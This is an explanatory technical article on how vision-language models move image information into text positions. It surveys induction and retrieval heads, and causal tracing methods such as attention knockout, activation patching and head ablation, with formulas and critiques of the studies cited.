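# How vision-language models move information from image tokens to text, and whether attention heads copy it

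## How does a language model receive an image, and what would it mean to copy from it?

A vision-language model is a language model that also takes images as input. Given a photograph of a street and the question "What colour is the bus?", it answers in words. The usual design converts the photograph into vectors, often several hundred, and places them in the same input sequence as the question. The model generates its answer at the end of that sequence, so information about the bus has to move from image positions to text positions.

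In text-only models, certain attention heads (the units that pass information between positions) copy words from one part of a text to another, and researchers can identify these heads with fairly simple tests. Vision-language models might have heads that copy from pictures in the same way, but researchers designed the tests for words, and a picture does not enter the model as words.

### One sequence for image and text

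The model has three parts. An image encoder cuts the picture into a grid of equal patches and computes a vector for each. A connector, which may be as small as a single matrix, converts those vectors to the width the language model uses. The language model then handles the converted vectors, called image tokens, like the vectors of word pieces. Each image token represents a patch or region of the picture. Developers often start from a ready-made encoder such as CLIP and a ready-made language model such as Llama 2.

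Zhang, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-modal Information Flow in Multimodal Large Language Models*, write the input as

$$I = [v_1, \dots, v_{N_V}, t_1, \dots, t_{N_T}],$$

with $N_V$ image tokens followed by $N_T$ word pieces. The two kinds of vector have different origins. A word piece belongs to a fixed vocabulary, and the model looks its vector up in a table. No table exists for image tokens: the encoder computes them afresh for every picture, and they can fall anywhere in the space.

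A text position is a place in this sequence that holds a word piece of the prompt or the answer. The last position is the final place in the prompt, where the model predicts the first word of the answer. The language model is decoder-only, which means that a single stack of layers processes the whole sequence and predicts each word piece from what comes before it. A causal mask lets each position take in information only from itself and earlier positions.

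Every position has a running vector, the residual stream, to which every layer adds its output. Write $x_i^{\ell}$ for the vector at position $i$ after layer $\ell$, and leave out the normalisation steps, as Zhang and colleagues do. Then

$$x_i^{\ell} = x_i^{\ell-1} + a_i^{\ell} + f_i^{\ell},$$

where $a_i^{\ell}$ is the output of the layer's attention and $f_i^{\ell}$ the output of its feed-forward network. The feed-forward network works on position $i$ alone. Vectors from other positions enter only through the attention term, so attention is the only channel between positions. If no later position could attend to the image tokens in any layer, the answer could not depend on the picture at all. Information may still take several hops, say from an image token to a word of the question in one layer and from that word to the last position in a higher one, but each hop goes through an attention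 head. This is why researchers can trace the transfer by blocking attention between chosen positions, or by swapping vectors between runs, and observing the answer.

When the picture comes before the question, the mask prevents the image positions from receiving anything from the question. Their vectors are the same whether the user asks about the bus or the weather. Any selection of what matters for the question has to happen at later positions, in the heads that read from the image tokens.

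Some models use a different layout. DeepMind's Flamingo (2022) keeps the image vectors outside the text sequence and adds cross-attention layers that let text positions read from them. Google's PaliGemma (2024) uses a single sequence but drops the causal mask within the prompt. Image and question positions can therefore attend to each other, so the image vectors can depend on the question, and only the answer runs strictly left to right. Findings about the causal, single-sequence design may not hold for either model.

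### Where a head reads and what it writes

A layer's attention is the sum of several heads that work in parallel. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, rewrote the standard description of a head so that it splits into two jobs. For a head at position $t$ and a source position $s$, with the layer index left out,

$$A_{t,s}=\operatorname*{softmax}_{s\le t}\left(\frac{(W_Q x_t)\cdot(W_K x_s)}{\sqrt{d_h}}\right),\qquad o_t=\sum_{s\le t}A_{t,s}\,W_O W_V\,x_s .$$

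The equation on the left determines where the head reads. The matrix $W_Q$ turns the vector at position $t$ into a query, $W_K$ turns each candidate source vector into a key, and the softmax converts the match between query and keys into positive weights that sum to one ($d_h$ is the width of the head). The equation on the right determines what the head writes. $W_V$ extracts information from each source vector, $W_O$ maps it back into the format of the residual stream, and the head adds the weighted sum at position $t$. The two halves are usually called the query-key (QK) circuit and the output-value (OV) circuit.

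Elhage and colleagues stress that one can study which tokens a head reads separately from what it does with them. If someone runs a model once, records every head's attention weights, and then runs it again with those weights frozen, each source position's contribution through a head is a fixed linear function of the vector at that position. Researchers can then study what the head does with the tokens it reads without also having to explain why it reads them.

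This matters when reading attention maps, the heat maps that many papers lay over a picture, because they show only $A$. Elhage and colleagues observed that when nothing in the context matches, heads sometimes put most of their weight on certain tokens whose value vectors $W_V x_s$ are small, so they move almost no information. They therefore prefer to plot value-weighted attention, which multiplies each weight by the length of the corresponding value vector.

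A head typically works in 64 or 128 dimensions, while the residual stream of a large model can have tens of thousands. $W_O W_V$ therefore passes on only a small part of the source vector, so a head could in principle carry information about a patch's colour but not its shape. In a middle layer, $x_s$ also contains information from other positions, which earlier layers have mixed in with the token that entered at position $s$. A head in layer 15 that attends to the image token for one patch may therefore pick up information about the patches before it.

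### Reading a vector as words

After the final layer $L$, the model multiplies the vector at the last position $N$ by an unembedding matrix $E$, which has one row for every entry in the vocabulary. The result is one score per word piece, called a logit, and a softmax turns the logits into probabilities:

$$P = \operatorname{softmax}(E\,x_N^{L}).$$

The logit lens applies the same matrix to a vector from an earlier layer to show which words the model would rank highest if it stopped there. For a text model halfway through a sentence, these words often include plausible continuations well before the final layer.

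*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that the method fails to produce plausible predictions for the language models BLOOM and GPT-Neo. It also reports that the outputs can be hard to interpret even where the method seems to work, because a model may represent the same feature differently in different layers. The paper proposes the tuned lens, which adds a small trained correction for each layer. A more basic problem is that every vector of the right width yields some ranking of words under $E$. A fitting word at the top is decent evidence that the vector encodes it, but a list of nonsense is much weaker evidence that the information is missing, since it may lie in a direction that $E$ does not capture.

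We can also apply $E$ to the output $o_t$ of a single head. This gives the head's direct effect on every word's logit, ignoring whatever later layers do with its output. The standard test for copying uses this calculation.

### Induction heads

If a text contains "blue heron" and then "blue" again a few lines later, many language models will favour "heron" as the next word. The general pattern is A B … A, followed by B. Elhage and colleagues worked out how small models complete this pattern. The circuit needs two attention heads in different layers.

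The head in the lower layer is a previous-token head, which attends from each position to the one just before it. At "heron" it reads "blue" and adds information about it to the residual stream, so the vector there separately encodes the current word and the word before it. The head in the higher layer, the induction head, computes its keys from this information about the previous word. At the second "blue", its query encodes "blue" and best matches the key at "heron", the position preceded by "blue". The head therefore attends to "heron" (B) rather than the earlier "blue" (A), and its output-value circuit raises the logit of "heron".

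A single layer cannot produce this behaviour. In the first layer, the attention score between two positions depends only on the tokens at those positions, but this behaviour requires a score that depends on the token before the source. When the current word has no earlier occurrence, the induction head attends to the first token and contributes nothing.

The circuit holds up well under independent checks, at least in small models. Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research described a replication in two-layer models without feed-forward networks, in a comment published with the follow-up paper, *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022). His group replaced each head's attention scores with an idealised version and compared the change in loss with the increase caused by removing the head. Exact previous-token attention recovered 99% of the loss difference for the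 lower head. For the induction head, a simple rule (attend to the first token and to exact matches of the pattern) recovered about 65%, and extending the rule to match two preceding words added another 10%. The textbook account therefore explains most, but not all, of what the induction head does.

For larger models, whose weights are harder to analyse, Olsson and colleagues defined induction heads by their behaviour on random sequences, where ordinary word statistics cannot help. A head must pass two tests to count as an induction head.

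- *Prefix matching.* Take 25 random tokens, repeat the sequence four times, and run the model. The score is the average attention that goes from each token to the tokens right after its earlier copies, where an induction head should be reading.
- *Copying.* Take 25 random tokens and compute the head's direct effect on the logits. Subtract the mean and set negative values to zero, so that only increases count. The score is the share of the total increase, among the tokens in the sample, that goes to the token the head attends to, rescaled to run from −1 to 1.

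Prefix matching measures a head's query-key circuit, while copying measures its output-value circuit, so a head can score high on one and low on the other. In models with more than 16 layers, Olsson and colleagues found a few heads that score well on prefix matching but negatively on copying. These heads attend to the same position an induction head would, but they do not promote the word at that position.

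Even for text, nobody has a fully satisfactory definition of copying. Elhage and colleagues considered the matrix $E\,W_O W_V\,W_E$, where $W_E$ is the table of word vectors. Each entry gives how much attending to one word changes the logit of another. A head that copies should have large values on the diagonal and mostly positive eigenvalues. By the eigenvalue measure, 10 of the 12 heads in a one-layer model were copying heads. But they also point out that a matrix can have only positive eigenvalues even when attending to some tokens lowers those tokens' logits. And in slightly larger models they often saw heads that copy a mixture of gender, number and tense from nearby words, rather than a particular word, so that the model picks the right pronoun.

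### Retrieval heads and concept-level induction heads

Another definition comes from research on long documents. In a needle-in-a-haystack test, a researcher hides one sentence, the needle, in thousands of words of unrelated text and then asks about it. One such needle is that the best thing to do in San Francisco on a sunny day is eat a sandwich in Dolores Park. In *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) looked for the attention heads that retrieve the needle.

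Their criterion works word piece by word piece while the model writes its answer. A head gets credit for a word piece $w$ if $w$ belongs to the needle and the position that receives the head's largest attention weight lies inside the needle and holds $w$. If $k$ is the set of word pieces in the needle and $g_h$ the set for which head $h$ earned credit, then

$$\text{retrieval score}(h)=\frac{|g_h\cap k|}{|k|}.$$

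A score of 0.9 on a ten-piece needle means the head attended to the right piece nine times. Wu and colleagues averaged the score over roughly 600 tests per model, with contexts of 1,000 to 50,000 tokens, and called a head a retrieval head if its average was above 0.1. In the Llama 2, Mistral, Yi and Qwen1.5 models they examined, about 3% to 6% of heads met this threshold, while 45% to 73% scored exactly zero.

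The score measures copying only indirectly, because it is based on where a head attends and what the whole model outputs, not on what the head writes. An ordinary induction head would also get credit partway through the answer. After the model has generated "Dolores", such a head attends to "Park" in the needle, and "Park" comes next. Head masking gives stronger evidence. When Wu and colleagues removed the top 50 retrieval heads, every model's score on the needle test fell below 50, while removing the same number of random heads had a much smaller effect. A model missing some of its retrieval heads might mention the sandwich but leave out the park, and a model missing all of them gave a fluent wrong answer, such as visiting the Golden Gate Bridge. These results come from text models of 2023 and 2024, but *From Interpretability to Performance* (2026) starts from the same definition, which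 credits a head whenever the token it attends to most is the token the model generates.

All the measures so far count single word pieces. Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, asked whether some heads copy whole words or meanings. Models split rarer words into pieces, so "waxwing" becomes "w", "ax", "wing". The test prompt contains a run of random tokens followed by "waxwing", then the same random tokens again, then "w". A corrupted version replaces the first half with other random tokens, so there is nothing to copy. The researchers took one head's output at the position just before the final "w" in the intact run and inserted it into the corrupted run. Then they measured how much the probability of "ax" rose one step later. A head that copies only the next piece would raise the probability of "w" but not of "ax". If the probability of "ax" rises, the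 head was probably carrying the word as a unit.

Some heads do behave this way, and they hardly overlap with the heads that copy single pieces. These concept-level heads attend to the end of a multi-piece word, where earlier work had located information about the whole word, while ordinary token-level induction heads attend to the next piece. In Llama-2-7b, removing the concept-level heads lowered accuracy on translating words and giving synonyms or antonyms, but the model could still copy verbatim. Removing the token-level heads left it able to translate but unable to copy nonsense strings. With the top 32 token-level heads removed, it paraphrased a sentence it was asked to repeat. Llama-3-8b and OLMo-2-7b gave similar results, but Pythia-6.9b's were less clear when the token-level heads were removed.

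The most suggestive precedent for images is a head that helps translate a French word into English. Such a head copies across a change of form, because the two words share a meaning but no word pieces.

### Why these tests fail on image tokens

Prefix matching requires repeated tokens. The second "blue" is the same vocabulary entry as the first, so it has the same vector from the table. Image tokens rarely repeat in this way. Two photographs of one bus give different vectors, and so do two patches of bus within one photograph, because the encoder mixes each patch with its surroundings. An experimenter can force exact repetition by putting the same picture into the prompt twice. Otherwise, a head would generally have to match patches by similarity, and the experimenter would have to decide how similar two patches must be to count as the same item.

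The copying test fails more completely. It asks whether a head raises the logit of the token it attends to, and an image token has no logit. The matrix $E$ has rows for word pieces only, so the model can never emit an image token as output. The weight-based version, $E\,W_O W_V\,W_E$, is no better off, because $W_E$ lists word vectors and there is no corresponding list of image vectors to put in its place. (Models that convert pictures into codes from a fixed codebook, such as Meta's Chameleon of 2024, are an exception.)

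Wu's retrieval score doesn't work for images. It credits a head only when the attended token and the emitted token are identical. They never are when the needle is a picture, so every head scores zero, even one that did all the retrieval. *Can Retrieval Heads See Images?* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) raises the same objection, that a model can answer from a chart, a table or a photo without copying any text from the prompt. The paper drops the condition on the emitted token and scores a head by the total attention from the question's tokens to the evidence's tokens, whether text or image. This score works for pictures, but it no longer takes the output into account. Li and colleagues acknowledge that raw attention is not by itself a causal explanation, and they mask the heads as a separate check.

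If a word stands in for the image token, the experimenter has to choose which word. One might say that a head copies if it attends to a patch of the bus and raises the logit of "bus". But the same patch could also stand for "red", "metal", "window" or "vehicle", and a head that passes on the colour would fail a test that looks for the object. The concept-level heads of Feucht and colleagues suggest that a looser notion of copying can still be rigorous, but their score also relies on word pieces in both the input and the output, so the experimenter knows exactly which word went in and which piece should come out.

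### Attending, carrying and copying

It helps to separate three claims that papers on vision-language models often run together under words like "retrieve" or "look at".

The weakest claim is that a head *attends* to an image token, meaning that the weight $A_{t,s}$ is large when $s$ is an image position. Anyone can read this weight off the model's activations. But a head can attend strongly to a token and still move almost nothing from it, as some heads in text models do.

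A head *carries* information from an image token if its output $o_t$ depends on what that token contains. *Heads That Write, Not Just Point* (2026) tests this by training a retriever on a single head's output and checking whether the retriever can pick the right picture from a pool of held-out images, each represented by the average of its image tokens. Heads that succeed are "writer" heads, while "pointer" heads single out the right picture by their attention. Success shows that the output contains the information, but a trained retriever may pick up details that no later layer uses. To show that the answer depends on those details, researchers have to intervene on the model itself.

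A head *copies* if its output promotes the item it attended to, which is a stronger claim than saying it moves information. For example, the previous-token head in the induction circuit carries the identity of "blue" to the position of "heron". The whole circuit depends on this step, but the head is labeling a position there, not making "blue" the next word. To claim that a head copies from an image token, researchers have to specify what stands in for the patch, whether a word or some other representation, and show that the head promotes it. They also have to show that the promoted item depends on the picture. If they repaint the bus from red to blue and leave the rest of the prompt alone, the head's output should shift from "red" to "blue".

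## How do researchers trace where image information goes?

An attention map cannot show whether the answer depends on what a head reads. To find out, researchers change something inside the model and observe how the answer changes. They can block attention between two groups of token positions (attention knockout), copy an activation from one run into another (activation patching), or remove a head. Researchers developed these methods on text models. Applying them to images is harder, mainly because it is difficult to change one fact in an image without changing anything else.

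### Attention knockout

Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, introduced attention knockout to study how GPT-2 and GPT-J complete sentences such as "Beats Music is owned by" with "Apple". If the last position may not attend to "Beats Music" in certain layers and "Apple" becomes much less likely, the model needed that connection there. Zhang and colleagues applied the method to vision-language models of the LLaVA family, in five steps:

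1. Pick the reading positions, for example the words of the question, and the source positions, for example all the image tokens.
2. Pick a window of $k$ neighbouring layers around layer $\ell$.
3. In those layers, and in every head, add minus infinity to the attention score between each reading position and each source position. The softmax turns these scores into weights of exactly zero.
4. Run the model on the same prompt and record the new probability of its original answer.
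5. Move the window up one layer and repeat.

Formally, each head adds a mask $M$ to its attention scores before the softmax. With $\mathcal{R}$ for the reading positions, $\mathcal{S}$ for the source positions and $\mathcal{W}$ for the layers in the window,

$$M_{t,s}^{\ell}=\begin{cases}-\infty & \text{if } s>t,\ \text{or if } t\in\mathcal{R},\ s\in\mathcal{S}\ \text{and}\ \ell\in\mathcal{W},\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

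The first index is the position that attends, and the second is the position it attends to. The condition $s>t$ is the ordinary causal mask. Zhang and colleagues follow this order when they define the causal mask, but their printed equation for knockout swaps the two indices. Taken literally, the equation would stop image positions from attending to the question, which the causal mask already prevents, so the knockout would have no effect. Their text describes the intended direction.

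If $p_1$ is the probability of the answer in the intact model and $p_2$ its probability after the cut, the relative change is

$$p_c=\frac{p_2-p_1}{p_1}\times 100 .$$

A fall from 0.80 to 0.56 counts as −30%. Zhang and colleagues analysed only questions that the model answers correctly, so their curves don't show what happens when it answers incorrectly.

What a blocking experiment shows depends on which positions are separated. Blocking the last position from the image tokens closes the direct route, but the question words can still take up image information and pass it on. The answer may therefore still depend on the image even if this block causes only a small drop. Blocking the question words from the image tokens closes the indirect route and leaves the direct one open. Zhang and colleagues also divided the image tokens into those that cover an object named in the question and the rest,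 and blocked each group separately.

The results depend heavily on how many layers the experimenter blocks at once. If only one layer is blocked, the same information can cross in a neighboring layer, and anything that crossed earlier is still in the residual stream. Geva and colleagues call this leakage and reduce it by blocking a window of several layers. In GPT-2, blocking the words that express the relation ("is owned by") made no significant difference in a single layer, but it did in wider windows. Zhang and colleagues blocked the last position from attending to the question in LLaVA-1.5-13b, using questions that offer a choice between two attributes. The probability of the answer fell by less than 3% at worst with a one-layer window, by about 30% with nine layers and by more than 50% with fifteen.

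Wider windows produce larger effects but locate them less precisely. A nine-layer window covers almost a quarter of that model's forty layers, and a dip at layer 20 shows only that something between layers 16 and 24 mattered. When Zhang and colleagues widened the window, two separate dips in one of their curves gradually merged into one. The size of a drop is hard to interpret without knowing the window's width, and percentages from papers with different windows are hard to compare.

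### Where the blocked weight goes

A head's attention weights sum to one, so blocking it from attending to image tokens increases its weights on the remaining tokens. Suppose a head at the last position can attend to two image tokens and one text token, with scores of 2, 1 and 1. The softmax gives weights of 0.576, 0.212 and 0.212. Blocking both image tokens raises the text token's weight to 1, about 4.7 times its original value.

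Let $v_1$, $v_2$ and $u$ stand for what the head would write if it gave all its weight to the first image token, the second image token or the text token. The head's output changes from $0.576v_1+0.212v_2+0.212u$ to $u$. The difference is

$$-0.576\,v_1-0.212\,v_2+0.788\,u .$$

The first two terms are what the experimenter wanted to remove. The third is a side effect. The head now writes the text token's content at almost five times its usual strength, and this increase, rather than the missing image information, may be what makes the answer worse. In general, if the blocked tokens held a share $m$ of the attention weight, every remaining weight is multiplied by $1/(1-m)$. The side effect is negligible for a head that gives 5% of its attention to the image. It is largest for heads that attend mostly to the image, which are the ones researchers most want to understand.

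In text models, attention to uninformative tokens can distort knockout results. Geva and colleagues found that blocking the last position from attending to the first position in the prompt substantially harmed the prediction, whatever word was there. Blocking attention to the subject of the sentence lowered the answer's probability by up to 60%, but only by up to 40% when they left the first position open. Image tokens that act as attention sinks could distort knockout results in the same way.

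Researchers can avoid the rescaling by leaving the attention weights alone and setting the value vectors of the blocked tokens to zero. Geva and colleagues describe a method of this kind as having effectively the same blocking effect as knockout. Both methods remove the image content, but in the example above the head would write $0.212u$ with zeroed values, instead of $u$ with knockout. If the two methods give different results, the rescaling is probably part of the reason.

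### Activation patching

Knockout tests whether information has to pass between certain positions in certain layers. To find out which activations hold the information, researchers swap them between runs. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe three runs. Their text example contrasts "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "The Colosseum is in". For a picture, the runs could look like this:

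- *Clean run.* The model sees a red bus and answers "red", and the experimenter stores its activations.
- *Corrupted run.* The model sees the same scene with a blue bus and answers "blue".
- *Patched run.* The model sees the blue bus again, but the experimenter overwrites one activation, such as the attention output of layer 12, with the stored one.

If the answer moves back towards "red", the inserted activation carried information about the colour that later layers could use. Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models*, measure this with the difference between two logits, $\Delta=\text{logit(correct)}-\text{logit(incorrect)}$. The indirect effect of a component $C$ in layer $L$, and the total effect of the corruption, are

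$$\mathrm{IE}(L,C)=\Delta_{\text{patched}}(L,C)-\Delta_{\text{corrupt}},\qquad \mathrm{TE}=\Delta_{\text{clean}}-\Delta_{\text{corrupt}} .$$

Suppose the difference between "red" and "blue" is 4 in the clean run, −2 in the corrupted run and 1 in the patched run. The indirect effect is 3 and the total effect is 6, so patching the component restores half of the difference lost to corruption.

The direction of the swap matters. The example puts a clean activation into a corrupted run, which researchers call denoising. Noising does the reverse. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) stresses that denoising tests whether an activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while noising tests whether it is necessary to maintain it. If two heads both carry the bus's colour and either is enough for the answer, denoising one restores "red", but noising one does nothing because the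 other still works. If the answer instead needs both heads, one for the bus's location and one for its colour, noising either one breaks the answer, but denoising only one achieves nothing. Running only one of the two experiments would therefore miss the heads in one of these cases.

Patching shows only that the activation is sufficient in combination with the rest of the input, because the patched run still contains the whole question and every part of the scene that the corruption left unchanged.

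The choice of measure can change which components look important. *How to use and interpret activation patching* recommends including a measure that is roughly linear in the logits, because most patching effects add up in logits and probabilities distort them. Suppose an intervention lowers the logit difference between the right and wrong answers to a yes/no question by 2, and consider only those two answers. If the difference falls from 5 to 3, the probability of the right answer falls from 0.993 to 0.953, a relative change of −4%. If it falls from 1 to −1, the probability falls from 0.731 to 0.269, a relative change of −63%. The knockout curves above use relative changes in probability, so differences between types of question may partly reflect how confident the model was before the intervention. Zhang and Nanda add that measuring probability can miss components that hurt performance.

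Patching also restores what the clean run did, whether that was right or wrong. Liu and colleagues asked five models whether an object was in a picture and included questions to which the models wrongly said yes. On those questions, restoring the components that normally support correct answers moved the models, on average, back towards the wrong answer.

### The first causal tracing of a vision-language model

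In *Towards Vision-Language Mechanistic Interpretability*, Palit, Pandey and colleagues (2023) built what they call the first causal tracing tool for a vision-language model. They adapted a form of activation patching that Meng and colleagues had used on text models in 2022 and applied it to BLIP. In BLIP, a question encoder reads the image vectors through cross-attention and a separate decoder produces the answer, so image and text don't share a single sequence.

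They chose questions about colour, which BLIP answered with 80% accuracy. It scored only 26% on location and 3% on counting, in part because its answers didn't match the expected format, with digits where the dataset had words. For each image they drew one noise sample and multiplied it into all 577 patch vectors. Then they restored one vector at a time, for one token in one layer, and calculated how much of the lost probability came back:

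$$\Gamma_{L,T}=\frac{p_{\text{patched}}-p_{\text{corrupt}}}{p_{\text{clean}}-p_{\text{corrupt}}} .$$

Only the last of the question encoder's twelve layers and the last three decoder layers made much difference. Palit and colleagues suggested that the image may play no part in the computation until the end, or that the final layers may override earlier ones that do contribute. The second explanation seems at least as likely, given the experiment's design. After an experimenter restores a vector in an early layer, later layers still receive the corrupted image through cross-attention, whereas a vector restored in the encoder's final layer goes to the decoder without further interference.

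Noise strength was another open problem. The researchers tried values from 0.1 to 30 and settled on 5, since weak noise leaves almost nothing to restore and strong noise makes restoration impossible. Recovery didn't fall smoothly as the noise grew, and they could not explain why. The study is best treated as the start of a method, and it provides little evidence about where single-sequence models move image information.

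### Noise, edits and swapped pictures

Liu and colleagues added Gaussian noise to every image token at the input of the language model in newer models, including Qwen3-VL-8B, InternVL3-14B and Llama-3.2-Vision-11B. The noise had a standard deviation three times that of the clean tokens, and it reduced accuracy on their yes/no questions to about 50%, which is chance. This method works for any picture and doesn't require a second one. But it removes the colour of the bus along with the bus, the street and all evidence that the input was a photograph, so a component can have a large indirect effect by restoring any of these.

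The noisy vectors are also unlike anything the model was trained on. Zhang and Nanda studied the consequences in text models by comparing noise with token replacement, which swaps "The Eiffel Tower" for "The Colosseum", for example. In GPT-2 XL, noise produced a clear peak in the feed-forward layers around layer 16 that was hardly visible with token replacement. Across window sizes, the noise peak was two to five times as high. In a second task, on GPT-2 small, the two methods identified different attention heads. Under noise, one head that earlier work had shown to help the answer appeared to harm it, and the head's normal attention pattern largely disappeared. On some arithmetic tasks, though, token replacement gave the sharper peak. Zhang and Nanda recommend token replacement because the corrupted prompt is then an ordinary prompt, but they don't conclude that results from noise are illusory.

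The nearest equivalent for images is to swap in another photograph. The model then receives a natural input, and the experimenter knows which wrong answer to expect. However, two photographs differ in many ways, and the same token position can cover different objects in each. Image token 200 may cover the bus in one picture and a tree in the other, so patching it inserts information about the bus where the rest of the run has a tree. In models such as LLaVA-1.6, which adjust the number of image tokens to the picture, the two runs may also differ in length.

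Wang, Hu and Jiang (2025), in *V-SEAM*, object to both approaches. They also criticise image pairs found by searching for similar photographs or created with an image generator, since these can differ in the background or the main object. They instead edit one object, one attribute or one relation between objects. GPT-4o first rewrites the question, for example changing "red" to "green". A segmentation tool then outlines the region, and an image editor repaints only that part. The researchers checked the edited pictures by hand and discarded about 10% of them. They kept a question only if the model answered it correctly for the original picture and gave a different answer for the edited one.

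This method comes closest to the text experiments and is probably the best choice for tracing where a particular fact travels, but it has limits. The image encoder mixes each patch with its surroundings, so repainting the bus also changes image tokens outside it, and restoring only the tokens in the edited region may not restore everything. Keeping only the edits that changed the answer favours facts the model relies on heavily. Wang and colleagues also measure only the logit of the correct answer, so a component that raises "yes" and "no" equally would score well without helping the model choose between them.

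### Removing a head

Patching every head at every position would take a very large number of runs. Even patching whole attention and feed-forward layers took Liu and colleagues 2 to 18 hours per model for 1,000 samples. To study individual heads, researchers more often remove them and measure what the model can no longer do. The table shows several kinds of removal for the head from the earlier example.

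| What the experimenter does | What the head then adds at the last position |
|---|---|
| Nothing | $0.576v_1+0.212v_2+0.212u$ |
| Adds minus infinity to the image scores | $u$ |
| Zeroes the image weights after the softmax | $0.212u$ |
| Zeroes the whole output | $0$ |
| Replaces the output by its average over many prompts | the average |
| Blocks one path | the original output, except to one later component |

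The methods in the second and third rows stop the head from using image tokens but still let it use text tokens. Zeroing the head's whole output also removes what it contributes from text. If accuracy then drops, the head matters for the task, but it may matter because it uses the question.

In *Investigating the Functional Roles of Attention Heads in Vision Language Models*, Jiang, Ma and colleagues (2025) nearly zero a head's output by multiplying its value vectors by 0.001. Zeroing a head can disturb later layers even if the head carried no information about the image, because those layers have adapted to whatever it normally writes, including any part that is the same for every prompt. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying reward models, labels zeroing as out-of-distribution by construction.

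Replacing the output by the head's average over many prompts keeps the constant part and removes what is specific to the picture. Wang and colleagues use a different average, over the other heads in the same layer:

$$\tilde{A}_h=\frac{1}{H-1}\sum_{h'\neq h}A_{h'} ,$$

where $A_h$ is the output of head $h$ and $H$ the number of heads in the layer. They argue that this preserves the overall structure of the layer, but it can do so only roughly. Each head has its own output matrix, so the third number in one head's output means something different from the third number in another's. The average, once it passes through head $h$'s matrix, may add something to the residual stream that no head would normally write.

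Blocking one path is the most selective option. A head in layer 12 may affect the final logits directly and also influence where a head in layer 20 attends. Path patching changes the first head's output for only one chosen later component, and all other components receive the original. It takes a separate run for each pair of components, but simpler methods can miss important heads. Zhang and Nanda patched single heads in GPT-2 small and measured the effect by probability or logit difference. With either measure, they found at most one of the three heads that earlier work had identified as copying the answer to the last position. They concluded that finding the whole circuit takes path patching and extensive manual inspection.

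### Backup paths and control heads

When an experimenter removes a head and the output doesn't change, another head may have performed the same function. Removing or restoring whole groups helps detect this. Liu and colleagues sorted the important components of each model into two groups, one that supports correct answers and one that is more active in hallucinations. They restored all the components in each group together and compared the joint effect with the sum of the individual effects, ignoring signs. Across 20 combinations of model, group and sample type, the joint effect was between 7% and 69% of the sum, with a mean of 32%.

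They interpret this as redundancy, with many components carrying the same evidence. That may be right, but two other arrangements would give the same numbers. If one component feeds another, restoring either can bring back the answer, so the sum counts the same information twice. Components could also have opposite effects, such as +1 and −1, which cancel in the joint run but add up to 2 if their signs are ignored. Even on correctly answered questions, 17% to 39% of the individual effects in the supporting group were not positive, so some of the shortfall probably comes from cancellation.

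A large drop after removing many heads isn't informative by itself either, since enough damage will break any model. Jiang and colleagues removed random heads from Qwen2.5-VL-3B and saw little change up to 10% of the total, but a sharp decline above 25%. When they removed the 10% of heads most closely associated with mathematical reasoning, accuracy on such questions, as judged by another language model, fell to zero, compared with 66% after removing as many random heads. But a model that no longer wrote sensible text would also score zero. More convincingly, they found that removing heads did more damage when those heads were associated with the ability being tested than when they were associated with a different one.

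The effects can also be small. In LLaVA-1.5-7b, removing the ten heads that Wang and colleagues had ranked as most helpful lowered average accuracy from 84.7% to 82.3%, while removing ten random heads left it at 84.6%. In InstructBLIP, removing the top ten heads lowered accuracy from 87.0% to 82.3%, while removing ten random heads left it at 87.3%. The selected heads contribute more than random ones, but both models still answer most questions correctly without them.

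It is also safer to choose heads on one set of questions and test them on another, because the heads that look most important on any one set will look that way partly by chance. Liu and colleagues chose the strength of their intervention on 100 questions and measured its effect on 400 others. Weakening the same number of randomly chosen components at the same strength tended to increase hallucination, by as much as 7.2 percentage points in Llama-3.2-Vision.

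Random heads from across the model are still a poor comparison if the selected heads cluster in a few layers. Zhang and colleagues zeroed the attention output at the question positions for up to nine consecutive layers and decoded words from the final vectors there. The overlap with the original words fell by about 60% when they started at the first layer and by about 10% when they started at the last, though part of that gap arises because starting at the last layer left only one layer to zero. A group of early heads could therefore look special just because early layers matter for almost everything. A fairer control matches the number of random heads in each layer to the number of selected heads there.

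## At which layers does image information reach the text?

In the LLaVA models, image information moves into the question tokens mainly in the first third of the layers, and from there to the last position around the middle layers. The evidence is mostly from knockout experiments published in 2024. Other experiments find that the model still uses image tokens at two thirds of its depth or later, yet a 2024 pruning method discards half of them after layer 2 with little loss. These results measure different things, so they conflict less than they seem to.

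### Blocking the question from the picture

Zhang and colleagues studied both sizes of LLaVA-1.5 (7b and 13b), a 7b version of its successor LLaVA-1.6, and Llama3-LLaVA-NEXT-8b, which is built on Llama 3. All four use the same CLIP image encoder. The 13b model has 40 layers and the others have 32. Their questions come from GQA, a dataset of real photographs in which annotators have marked the objects with boxes. They left out simple checks such as "Is the apple red?" and kept six types of question:

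| Type | Example | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| ChooseAttr | What was used to make the door, wood or metal? | Wood |
| ChooseCat | Which piece of furniture is striated, bed or door? | Bed |
| ChooseRel | Is the door to the right or to the left of the bed? | Right |
| CompareAttr | What is common to the bike and the dog? | Color |
| LogicalObj | Are there either women or men that are running? | No |
| QueryAttr | In which part of the image is the dog? | Left |

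Each type has about 920 image-question pairs on average.

Blocking the question positions from attending to the image tokens in LLaVA-1.5-13b, with a nine-layer window, produced two dips in the probability of the answer. Windows around layers 0 to 4 lowered it by about 60% on average. Windows around layer 10 lowered it by about 21% on average for ChooseAttr, ChooseCat, ChooseRel and QueryAttr, and by less for the other two question types. These windows overlap, since one centred on layer 4 reaches up to layer 8 and one centred on layer 10 reaches down to layer 6. But the dips also appear with narrower windows, so they are unlikely to be the same transfer measured twice.

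Zhang and colleagues then used the boxes to divide the image tokens into those inside and those outside the named objects. Blocking the question from the outside patches accounted for most of the early dip, and blocking it from the objects' patches accounted for most of the dip near layer 10. They conclude that the question positions first take up general information about the whole picture, then details of the objects the question mentions.

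The evidence supports the order of the two transfers better than it supports this interpretation of them. An object's box often covers a small part of the photograph, so the patches outside it usually outnumber those inside, and blocking them removes more content. Blocking random groups of patches of the same sizes would help separate the effect of the patches' relevance from the effect of how many are blocked.

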